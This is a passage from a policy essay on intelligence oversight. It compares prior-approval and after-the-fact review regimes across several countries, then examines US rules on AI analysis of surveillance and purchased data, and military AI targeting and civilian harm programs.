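In August 2026 the government published a bill to replace both laws. The official announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026), argues that the agencies often lack the time to have each hack checked beforehand. The bill would let them act faster when it is obvious who the adversary is. A single new body with the power to halt unlawful investigations would replace the TIB and the CTIVD, and a court would settle disputes.

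Both existing bodies had asked for a single supervisor, but they objected to the bill that would create one. In a joint view published by CTIVD (2026), they called the bill "not in balance" because it widens the agencies' powers while reducing independent checks or moving them to a later stage. They also questioned its provisions on bulk data and AI, and the reduced role of ministers in intrusive decisions. Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026) reports that they said the new body would get too little money and staff. The delays of 2024 and 2025 lend weight to that objection.

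Jacobs and Jansen, two computer-security and legal scholars, were more supportive of the government's approach. Their *Factsheet voorgenomen wijzigingen in de Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* argued that the emphasis should move to supervision during and after operations. The disagreement with the oversight bodies is therefore largely about whether the later checks would be strong enough to replace the earlier ones.

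The bill also allows emergency powers in "exceptional circumstances," with parliament's consent. Barbara Kathmann, an opposition member, accepted the need for speed in a crisis but thought the drafters had not limited the powers carefully enough, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026). The government hopes to have a new law in place by July 2028, when the temporary one expires.

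### Canada

In the early 1970s, officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's security service burned a barn to prevent a meeting of radicals, opened mail, and secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal political party. In 1977 the government appointed the McDonald Commission to investigate, and in 1981 the commission recommended taking security intelligence away from the police. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act of 1984 created a civilian agency, CSIS, with no power of arrest. CSIS needs a minister's approval and then a warrant from a Federal Court judge to tap a phone. A separate committee reviewed the agency's work afterwards.

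On 23 June 1985, less than a year after CSIS began work, a bomb destroyed Air India Flight 182 and killed all 329 people aboard. CSIS had been watching Talwinder Singh Parmar, whom investigators regard as the leader of the plot. It had taken about five months to get a warrant to tap his phone, partly because it was busy moving the old service's wiretaps to the new warrant system, and it then erased most of the recordings. In 2010, a public inquiry led by John Major, a retired Supreme Court judge, criticized these failures and the poor cooperation between CSIS and the police.

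Officers at the new agency, CSIS, had thought that they should not collect evidence for the police and that the law required them to keep as little as possible. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2008 that CSIS had misread the act, which required it to keep its operational notes. As with the wall in the United States, officers separated intelligence from police work more strictly than the law required. A faster warrant might not have been enough, though, because the wiretap did start about three months before the bombing, and a backlog in translating the recordings also kept CSIS from using them.

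Canada's second big reform was the National Security Act, 2017, which became law in June 2019. It set up a single review agency that can follow an investigation across every federal department, which the earlier committee could not do. The agency's findings are not binding. A separate intelligence commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain ministerial decisions before they take effect, including those that authorize the signals intelligence agency to collect foreign communications. In an emergency, the minister can authorize collection without the commissioner's approval for up to five days.

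### Germany

The German parliament opened an inquiry in March 2014 into the surveillance that Snowden had revealed. The inquiry showed that the Federal Intelligence Service, the BND, had searched intercepted traffic for the NSA using search terms that included European targets. In 2015, during the inquiry, the BND stopped passing internet data to the NSA because the Americans would not justify each term. Sharing resumed in early 2016. The pause was a clear loss of capability, caused by political pressure rather than a new statute.

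A 2016 law gave the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, explicit authority to intercept communications between foreigners abroad. Foreign journalists challenged it, and in May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled its central provisions unconstitutional. The court held that the constitution's protections for private communications and the press bind German officials even when they spy on foreigners abroad. It accepted that bulk surveillance could be lawful with proper limits, and it left the old rules in force until the end of 2021 so the BND could keep intercepting communications while parliament rewrote them.

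The new law created an Independent Control Council. A panel of six former senior judges reviews the BND's bulk collection orders before they take effect, and a second branch checks the agency's data processing as it happens. In urgent cases, one panel member can give provisional approval. The court's ruling gives foreigners abroad more protection than Section 702 does.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers had authorized surveillance themselves for decades. After the Snowden disclosures, three official or independent reviews recommended a single clear statute, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced a "double lock," which requires both a minister and a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, to approve a warrant before it takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant takes effect once the minister approves it, and the judge has three working days to decide.

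The same commissioners' office inspects the agencies afterwards. In 2019 it learned that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years kept data in systems that did not meet legal safeguards, while telling those who approved its warrants that it complied. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully. Advance approval had missed the problem because it relied on MI5's own description of how it handled the data.

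The 2016 act also required a warrant for bulk personal datasets, which are collections of data about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. The agencies complained that this covered material anyone could obtain, such as public data that companies and universities used freely to train machine-learning models. David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed the act for the government in 2023, broadly agreed. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A judge approves a category of such data, and the agency can add individual datasets without returning to the judge. Warrants for the more sensitive datasets now last twelve months instead of six.

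Britain relaxed a rule after eight years because it had caused documented inconvenience, not because of an attack. But the change depends on officials correctly identifying which data belongs in the less private category, and information that seems harmless alone may reveal much more when combined with other records.

### Israel

In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had no authority to shake suspects violently, hold them in painful positions or deprive them of sleep to break them down. A government commission had accepted "moderate" physical pressure in 1987. Chief Justice Aharon Barak acknowledged that the ruling would not make the service's work easier. The court left parliament to decide whether to authorize such methods by statute, within constitutional limits. An interrogator who used force to prevent an imminent attack could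 still argue necessity as a defense afterwards, but officials could not approve force in advance on that basis.

The Palestinian uprising that began a year after the ruling brought the emergency its critics had feared, with suicide bombings in Israeli cities. Even so, the Shin Bet's first statute, which parliament passed in February 2002, did not authorize physical pressure. It made the service answerable to the government and a parliamentary committee, but also let the head of the service authorize searches of telephone records without a judge. The statute does not govern the army, which runs Israel's AI targeting systems.

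Bombings peaked in 2002 and then fell sharply while the ruling remained in force. Military operations, arrests and the barrier in the West Bank also changed in those years, so the fall does not show that the banned methods were useless. The ban was also incomplete. Interrogators kept using force in cases they classed as urgent, human rights groups kept documenting it, and prosecutors almost never brought charges. The necessity defense had nearly become an emergency exception, with officials themselves deciding when it applied.

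### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

| Country and rule | Who decides | When | Emergency exception | Documented loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2017 act | Minister, then the TIB | Before, and at each extension | Minister approves orally; TIB reviews afterwards | Staff time moved from investigations to safeguards |
| Netherlands, 2024 temporary law | Minister and TIB for the operation; CTIVD supervises additions | Before and during | Same as above | A few decisions took over four weeks; automated analysis of bulk data unused |
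| Canada, 1984 act | Minister, then a Federal Court judge | Before; review afterwards | None for wiretaps in the original act | About five months to get one crucial warrant; recordings erased |
| Germany, law in force since 2022 | BND's superiors, then a panel of judges | Before; data checks during | One judge gives provisional approval | Agency complaints; no public measurement |
| United Kingdom, 2016 act | Minister, then a judicial commissioner | Before; inspections afterwards | Judge decides within three working days | Slower use of low-privacy datasets, by the agencies' account |
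| Israel, 1999 ruling on interrogation | Nobody may approve force; prosecutors judge necessity | Afterwards | Necessity as a defense | No reliable measurement |

Prior approval can prevent an unlawful search, while a later review can only end it and order the data destroyed. It also protects the officer, because an independent written decision makes the retroactive discipline Goldsmith described less likely. However, it causes delay, and the reviewer has to judge the agency's plan rather than its conduct.

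Supervisors who watch an operation can see what it collects, which would have exposed MI5's storage problem much sooner. They need enough staff with access to the agency's systems, and the power to stop the operation. Dutch supervisors had the legal power more than a year before they had enough staff. Officers also face more uncertainty under this design, because an operation that was proper may have to end days later.

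Dutch experience suggests keeping advance approval for starting an intrusive operation and using supervision for changes within it. In the MIVD example, the second server raises few new questions if the same hackers are using it, but moving to a bystander's server does raise them, and an agency would have a motive to treat that move as a minor change. The agency would have to record each of these decisions, and the supervisor would need to check a sample.

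### Limits of comparing countries

The effects of these countries' rules are hard to isolate because the rules weren't adopted at random. The Netherlands created the TIB when it gave its agencies cable interception powers, and their budgets have grown since, so any of these changes could explain a later gain or loss in effectiveness. Countries facing more serious threats may also choose looser rules, so their agencies might face more attacks, and have more successes, for reasons unrelated to the rules.

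The published figures also measure different things. One Dutch request can cover several powers, and one operation can produce four requests in a year, whereas a single British bulk warrant may cover a great many people. Most of these agencies also exchange intelligence, so a country may receive from an ally what its own agency is barred by law from collecting. The loss caused by the restriction then doesn't show up in that country.

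Comparing countries is even harder because emergencies are rare. In the break-even example, following the rule as written caused one failure in 200 years. Five countries observed for 20 years give only 100 years of experience, so the expected number of failures is one half. Even if the countries were otherwise identical, a researcher would probably see no failures and could not tell a harmful rule from a harmless one.

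Comparisons within one agency avoid some of these problems. Since 2024 the Dutch agencies have worked under both the 2017 law and a temporary law, with the same staff and allies. The temporary law covers only hostile states' hacking programs, so comparing all cases under one law with all cases under the other would be misleading. But some long operations moved from the 2017 law to the temporary one when they were extended, and the TIB has reports of what they produced before and after. The ministers could have those reports compared for each operation before parliament votes on the new bill.

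## AI in surveillance and the rules that reach it

A legal dispute has kept Dutch agencies from analyzing bulk data automatically. American agencies face few such obstacles, because most American surveillance law controls how the government obtains information, and only a few provisions limit what officials may infer from information they already hold.

This design was reasonable when people had to do the analysis. An FBI agent who recorded a hundred phone calls in 1978 had to find someone to listen to them, so the shortage of listeners limited surveillance even where no law did. Language models can now read every message in a database, and other software can compare the movements of millions of phones, but Congress has not written a limit to replace the one that shortage imposed.

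### One purchase, followed through the rules

Suppose an intelligence agency buys a year of phone location records from a data broker. Advertising software in ordinary apps produced the records, each of which contains a device number, a place and a time, but no name. Agencies call this commercially available information. The file includes the engineer in Ohio, although this time nobody suspects her of anything.

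In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days or more of a customer's location records. The majority called its decision narrow and left open techniques involving national security. The decision also does not settle whether the government needs a warrant for data it buys, because the government had compelled the company in that case. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought.

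FISA does not apply when an agency buys data, because the agency has not intercepted the data or compelled anyone to hand it over. A 1986 privacy law prohibits phone companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop them from selling the records to private buyers, and it does not cover many apps.

Executive Order 12333 does apply to purchased data. It lets intelligence agencies collect information about Americans only in listed categories, under procedures that the attorney general approves. One category is publicly available information, which under the Pentagon's procedures includes anything the public can buy. In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence added a common policy that requires agencies to document their purchases of sensitive data and protect it, but agencies choose most of the safeguards themselves, and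 no judge is involved. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance law, concludes in *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) that these internal rules do not meaningfully restrict the military's bulk purchases.

Next, a model finds where each phone spends the night and matches the address to property records to put a name to the phone. Phones that are often in the same room suggest who knows whom, and stops at airports reveal travel. The engineer's name is now linked to her church, her doctor and a colleague who flies abroad every month.

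The agency has collected nothing new at this point, so a rule about collection does not apply. *Carpenter* offers the best argument for a constitutional limit, because the majority worried about how much a long location trail reveals about a person's life and rejected the idea that a search is harmless if officials still have to draw inferences. However, its holding concerns how the government gets records. The procedures under Executive Order 12333 limit how long an agency may keep information about the engineer and who may see it, but do not prohibit the matching.

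The model then checks the names against Section 702 data to see who has written to a foreign target. Here a statute limits the analysis itself. An FBI employee needs approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before each U.S. person query, and staff at the other agencies must record why they expect the search to produce foreign intelligence.

Finally, the model ranks everyone by how closely their movements resemble those of known foreign agents, and analysts start at the top. No statute governs the ranking. A judge must find probable cause before the analysts can tap the engineer's phone, but the application need not mention that software picked her out, because FISA has no provision on AI. The analysts don't need a judge's approval to have border officers question her when she next flies home.

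| Step | Rules that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Buying location records | Executive Order 12333; ODNI's 2024 policy | Whether *Carpenter* covers purchases |
| Linking phones to names, contacts and travel | Limits on keeping and sharing information under Executive Order 12333 | The linking itself |
| Checking names against Section 702 data | FISA's query rules | Searches that use no American's name or number |
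| Ranking people | General policy on AI, weakened in June 2026 | The score, its accuracy and its use at the border |
| Tapping a phone | FISA order based on probable cause | Whether the judge learns how the case began |

The model could also use only Section 702 data or only purchased records. Most of the exposure comes from combining the two, which no single rule covers.

### When software does the searching

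FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Americans' communications from the stored data. If software enters the engineer's email address, it has run a U.S. person query, even if no employee typed anything. She has less protection if an analyst asks a model to summarize what a foreign target's contacts wrote about turbine design, and the model reads her message and includes her in the answer. That is probably not a U.S. person query under the existing definitions, because nobody entered a term that identifies her.

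Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, argues in *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* (2026) that AI tools could make the rules on individual searches matter much less. The group observes that reformers have concentrated since 2015 on warrants for individual searches and purchases.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's "advanced filter," which the bureau did not at first treat as a query. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports from a new PCLOB study that the Justice Department decided using the filter should count as a query, and that the FBI now records and restricts each use as though it were several queries. The government therefore classified the tool by what it did. By the same reasoning, any request that makes an AI model pick out an identifiable American's messages would count as a query.

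The government has not applied that reasoning consistently. On 9 April 2026 the *New York Times* revealed that the judge who renewed the program on 17 March had objected to tools that agencies built to process messages, as The American Prospect (2026) recounts. The opinion is secret, but according to a Brennan Center brief based on press reports, the FBI had adopted another filter like the one it shut down, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and the CIA used similar tools. If simple filters still caused this dispute eight years after Congress first wrote query rules into FISA, agencies are unlikely to classify a language model's reading of messages correctly without more specific instructions.

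Software could greatly improve record-keeping. In 2018 the special court found the agencies' procedures deficient partly because they did not require staff to record why a search for an American was justified, or to mark which searches involved Americans, according to Lawfare. A program can automatically log every request and every message it opens. Automatic logs would have captured the filter searches, whose violation rate remains unknown, as Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center told senators.

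A log is only useful if somebody can review it. In the year after the 2024 act took effect, Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,000 of the FBI's queries, one by one. If a model checked 10,000 highly ranked people against Section 702 data, using five phone numbers or addresses for each, it would run 50,000 queries in one job. Auditors would have to sample them or use software of their own. They would also find it harder to judge the reasons for a search, because a model can write a plausible justification for each query.

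Penalties also need adjusting. The FBI suspends the data access of any employee involved in an improper search, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). This penalty works because employees want to keep their access. When software makes the error, the penalty has to fall on whoever set the task or approved the tool, and the rules would have to name that person beforehand. Otherwise the agency would have to punish either nobody or an analyst who never saw the search, and punishing the analyst would encourage the fear Goldsmith described.

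### What the agencies have disclosed

Public evidence of actual use is thin and mostly indirect. The Brennan Center reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for combining intelligence and proposing targets, draws on material from data brokers and social media as well as satellites and drones. In early 2026 the Pentagon refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use the company's model to analyze purchased records about Americans. The refusal shows that officials wanted to keep the option, not that they had used it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) went a little further in *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), asserting that the government wants to apply AI to both brokers' data and Section 702 data.

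Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, describes the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reorganizing to adopt AI quickly. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Renewing it unchanged would keep the existing definition of a query.

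The U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in April, would require the government to list every AI system with access to unminimized FISA data. Officials have not yet removed unneeded information about Americans from this data. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence would have to explain who built each system, how it was tested, when it first got access and whether the FISA court had ruled on it. They would also have to publish an unclassified version and give notice before connecting any new system.

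The bill would make a repeat of the fight over filters less likely, because the court and the committees would hear about a tool before analysts began using it. But it would not ban any use or require the court's approval, and it covers purchased data only when a system with FISA access also uses it.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The executive branch did write rules about analysis before a scandal. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set the policy in October 2024, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) supplied the details. The framework's rules depended on how a system was used and how it affected people, regardless of how an agency had obtained the data.

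It prohibited agencies outright from using AI to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, and from circulating intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader. Because of the word "solely", an agency that ranked people by mosque attendance and foreign travel could have argued that it was not relying on worship alone.

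Other uses counted as high impact, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat when this could affect their liberty, job or entry into the country. The engineer's ranking would probably have counted as high impact if it significantly influenced such a decision. The agency would then have had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, check for bias between groups, train analysts not to trust the output too readily, and keep a named human accountable.

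An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards, but not the prohibitions, for a particular system. Waivers lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Department heads and the president's national security adviser had to be told of a waiver within three days, and agencies had to publish the total number each year. Under FISA's emergency exception, a judge examines the decision within days, but nobody outside the executive branch reviewed these waivers. Just Security noted that the 2024 memorandum required no reports to Congress.

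The safeguards were due to start in April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance." In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House said the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates." The framework existed to carry out the 2024 memorandum, so the framework's prohibitions presumably lapsed too.

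The new memorandum bars the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities," for censorship and for embedding ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable. The surveillance clause gives the engineer little added protection, because the purchase, the matching and the ranking all appear to be lawful. EPIC also objected that the text refers to the privacy of "American citizens," although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. A presidential memorandum cannot narrow FISA's protections, which also cover permanent residents.

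EPIC complained that the memorandum contained nothing equivalent to the framework. The memorandum did require a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September, and required it to follow the civilian government's AI rules where appropriate. Those rules require testing for their own category of high-impact AI, so some of the 2024 safeguards could return in another form. The president also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see part of the replacement.

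Executive Order 12333, the attorney general's procedures and the query rules attached to existing Section 702 approvals survived because they do not depend on the 2024 memorandum. ODNI's policy on purchased data, which predates the memorandum, also survived. The rules written specifically for analysis disappeared. Neither the framework nor its replacement gave anyone a right to sue.

### The bills and the case for them

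Senators Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Ron Wyden introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act in March 2026. It would renew Section 702, require warrants for searches of Americans' communications and stop the government from buying Americans' private data, according to *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). The purchase ban resembles the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed 219 to 199 in April 2024 but the Senate never took up.

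A separate Senate bill, S. 4738, would instead restrict access to search results. According to PolicyRisk's *S4738*, agencies could not see the results of a search for an American without a court order, consent, a threat to life or a narrow cybersecurity purpose. They would have to log each query with its terms, date, author and justification, and log each access to the results separately. Regulating access suits AI better than regulating the entry of search terms, because a model may run any number of searches before a person sees anything. But the drafters would need to say whether a program has "accessed" a message when it reads the text and passes on only a score.

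Reformers argue that requiring a warrant for searches about Americans would hinder the agencies little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argues that officials with good reason to think an American is involved in a threat could usually show probable cause, and that the Lee-Wyden bill has exceptions for emergencies. It also notes that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2023 that agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the program as a whole.

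The legal argument comes from the appeals court's ruling that a query is a separate Fourth Amendment event. In 2025 the trial judge in that case relied on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court required a warrant to search a phone that police had lawfully seized. By this reasoning, lawful collection does not make every later use lawful. This is the most direct challenge to collection-based rules, and it would apply to a model as well as an analyst. But the special court has taken a different view, and neither ruling settles whether the principle extends to data that agencies buy.

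### The agencies' case for automated sifting

Officials reply that searches matter most before anyone has probable cause. PCLOB's 2026 report defends U.S. person queries, which search communications the government has already collected, as a way to check tips, rule people out and find links between foreign threats and people in the country. It says repeated queries helped the FBI follow an American suspect across platforms and, in 2023, disrupt a potentially imminent attack on American infrastructure less than a month after first identifying him.

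The board reached this view after Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, and the account of the case came from the FBI. Still, the example shows which searches a warrant rule would restrict. Later searches would probably have qualified for an emergency exception, but agents ran the first one before they knew how urgent the case was. Whether they had probable cause at that point is not public.

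AI strengthens the argument for speed, since agencies hold far more material than they can read and foreign rivals are automating too. A series in Just Security made this case before 2025 and proposed that Congress judge AI projects by what they achieve over time instead of by fixed schedules, in return for more frequent and candid briefings. It mainly covered budgets and procurement, and its proposals would not remove any privacy rule.

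Richard Posner argued in a 2005 *Washington Post* article that sifting messages by machine does not invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being, and that it keeps most private messages from being read by any intelligence officer. If ten analysts would otherwise have read a suspect's entire inbox, software that shows them only the three relevant messages is less intrusive.

Suppose a model screens a million people, 100 of whom are working for foreign governments. If it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, analysts receive 90 correct names and 9,999 wrong ones, so less than 1 percent of the list is correct. For half the list to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

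Without the model, analysts could never have examined a million people and would have left most of the 9,999 alone. For them, the model increased the intrusion, even if no human read the messages of the other 990,000. The agencies' claim is therefore stronger when a model narrows the search of someone already under lawful investigation than when it looks for suspects in a large population.

### Which scandal would produce which rule

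The table is a forecast of what Congress might do if one of these uses became a scandal, based on the record since 1974 and the bills already drafted.

| Exposed abuse | Probable rule | What the rule could cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts use purchased locations to list people who attended protests or worshipped at certain mosques | Court order before buying Americans' data | Bulk location files, including the foreigners in them |
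| Software searches Section 702 data for thousands of Americans without approval | Warrant for each search, perhaps a ban on automated ones | Early checks on tips and warnings to victims of hacking |
| A mistaken score leads to a detention or a place on a watchlist | Testing, a human decision and a right to appeal | Some speed, but few sources of information |
| Officials direct a model at journalists or political opponents | Outside approval and criminal penalties | Little lawful work, unless analysts start avoiding anyone in politics |

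A ban on purchases looks the most probable of these. One chamber has already passed a version, and a list of worshippers is easier to explain to voters than a query procedure. The situation fits both Romano's and Coffee's accounts, since advocates have a bill ready and the Senate declined to act on it in a quiet year. The ban could also come long after the abuse. Someone detained because of a bad score would at least know that something had happened, but people on such a list would not know they were on it, so exposure would depend on a leaker or an auditor.

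Congress could also respond to a surveillance scandal by authorizing the practice, as it did with Section 702 after the 2005 wiretapping story. If the exposed AI system had caught a spy or prevented an attack, Congress might well approve it and have a court review its procedures once a year.

The intelligence lost under a ban on buying location data would depend on how the ban was written. Brokers keep location histories for their own customers, so if the ban had an emergency exception, an agency could probably buy the relevant records after an attack instead of stockpiling them beforehand. The 2015 phone-records reform similarly left the data with the companies, and agencies lost little useful intelligence. A ban would do more harm to searches that have no suspect yet, such as looking for a phone that appeared near several sabotaged power stations over the previous year. A ban would also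 be harder to limit to Americans, because a device number does not reveal its owner's nationality.

That last difficulty could turn a narrow rule into a broad one. This happened in 1999, when NSA staff could not easily sort their bin Laden reports and so put the warning on all of them. Engineers who cannot separate Americans from foreigners in a purchased file might disconnect the whole file from their models for the same reason, and analysts might not learn what the system no longer showed them.

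## AI in targeting and the Minab school strike

Unlike a surveillance abuse, a missile strike on the wrong building usually makes news within hours. But the armed forces hold most of the evidence about why a strike went wrong. For months, the Pentagon withheld its findings on how an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

### From detection to strike

American planners prepare an attack on a fixed site, such as a naval base, in steps. An analyst finds a building in satellite images or other intelligence and opens a record of its location, use and military importance. Other intelligence staff check that the information is accurate, which planners call vetting. Lawyers and operations staff then validate the target, checking that the law of war and the commander's orders allow the attack. They also compare the target with a no-strike list of places such as schools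 and hospitals. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it might kill, and a commander approves the strike. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. For something that moves, such as a missile launcher, staff go through much the same steps in hours or minutes.

A fixed target may stay on file for years before anyone attacks it, which leaves time for careful checking but also for the record to go out of date. If a naval building becomes a school and nobody updates the files, the no-strike list will not include the school, so checking the target against the list will find nothing wrong.

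The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify vehicles and people in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, shows information from satellites, drones and other sources on one map and marks objects that its algorithms detect. Staff can turn a detection into a proposed target, see which weapons could reach it, and send the proposal for approval. The software therefore influences which targets staff notice, which they deal with first and how quickly proposals move, though a commander still approves the strike.

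Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that the military had used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, including in the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. The military later used chatbots as well. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer declared under oath that a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war, when American forces used "over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That contribution could have been anything from summarizing reports to ranking targets.

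American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, ten times as many as staff could have processed before Maven. American and Israeli forces had 17,000 targets in 40 days, according to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties.

If a hypothetical team of 50 people reviews targets for 12 hours a day, it can spend six person-hours on each of 100 targets, but only 36 person-minutes on each of 1,000. This time pressure applies mainly to targets that staff find during the fighting, because planners can check the others beforehand. Hurried reviewers are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

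### Lavender and Gospel

These questions came up earlier in Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described two targeting systems. Its sources were mainly intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and a sample check suggested that about 10 percent of its choices were wrong. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

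The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It described Gospel as a source of recommendations for human analysts.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that scores people can work as the officers described, whatever the military calls it, and a requirement to examine each target does not show how long anyone spent doing so. But the officers were anonymous, and the military has not opened the systems' records to outsiders. Human Rights Watch (2026) has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and notes that only some of them use AI. A critic interviewed by Responsible Statecraft argued that reviewers may rubber-stamp the output, and may be unable to check it thoroughly if they cannot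 trace how a system produced it.

The systems' effect on the number of targets is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said before the war that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the new software had produced 100 in a day. A shortage of targets had limited bombing, much as a shortage of people to listen once limited wiretapping.

### The Pentagon's civilian harm program

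In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, according to Just Security. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake after reporters investigated. Later that year, the *New York Times* exposed more civilian deaths in Syria and Iraq. In January 2022 the defense secretary ordered a plan to prevent and investigate such harm, and the Pentagon published it that August.

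In 2018, before the scandal, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties. The department did not issue a full policy until December 2023, more than five years later but only 16 months after the plan. The law had little effect until public anger gave officials a reason to carry it out.

The plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. It put specialists in the regional commands to map where civilians live and what services they depend on, so commanders could foresee a strike's effects. Other staff would examine reports of deaths. Red teams would challenge planners' assumptions to try to catch mistaken targets before anyone fired. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train the commands and collect lessons, and a shared database would hold records of past harm.

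The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives and partly completed four. Progress had been slow even under the administration that wrote the plan. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024.

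In February 2025, the acting head of policy at the Pentagon and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating the center or sharply reducing it. The Army also wanted to rescind the plan and the policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices had already stopped work. One command official did not want to spend resources on a program that might soon change, and the Army halted all its activities under the plan. The department fully completed none of the 11 objectives.

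| Part of the program | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the protection center | 40 in January 2025 | Nine by the end of 2025 |
| Civilian harm team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East | About 10 | One |
| Specialist staff across the military | More than 160 at the end of 2024 | About a tenth of that |
| Shared database | Due on 1 October 2025 | Army stopped paying for it |
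| Steering committee | Seven meetings by December 2024 | No meetings by September 2025 |
| Yearly money | $72.8 million estimated need | $11.6 million from Congress for fiscal 2026 |

The center's figures come from its unreleased annual report, which The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* counts seven remaining staff, apparently leaving out two members of the military. That article's staffing and funding figures come from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for the program. The inspector general's findings are broadly consistent with these accounts.

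### Why the law saved the office but not the staff

Hegseth could not abolish the center or the policy on his own. Section 184 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 2022, requires the defense secretary to operate the center and lists nine purposes for it. The 2018 law, which the Code prints as a note to section 134, requires a policy that meets specific criteria and a senior civilian who oversees compliance with it. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal section 184, but the inspector general found both duties still in force a year later.

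These laws assign tasks without setting staffing or funding levels, and the Pentagon read them narrowly. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, argued that the department complied with section 134 because it had appointed the senior official, and with section 184 because the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee the policy and that the center must carry out its assigned work. The abandoned database alone was meant to serve three of the center's nine purposes. Colby declined to write a compliance plan, which an inspector general can recommend but not order.

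On 13 May 2026, the day the watchdog published its findings, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." No court or prosecutor pursued the charge. This fits Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's view that rules without penalties depend on a Congress willing to enforce them. Congress controlled the funding but provided less than a sixth of the estimated need.

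Because of the statutes, the center still has a legal mandate, a small staff and a claim on future budgets. The 2024 framework on AI, by contrast, rested on a presidential memorandum and was presumably revoked with one signature. A later secretary could rebuild the center without a new law, although hiring would again take years.

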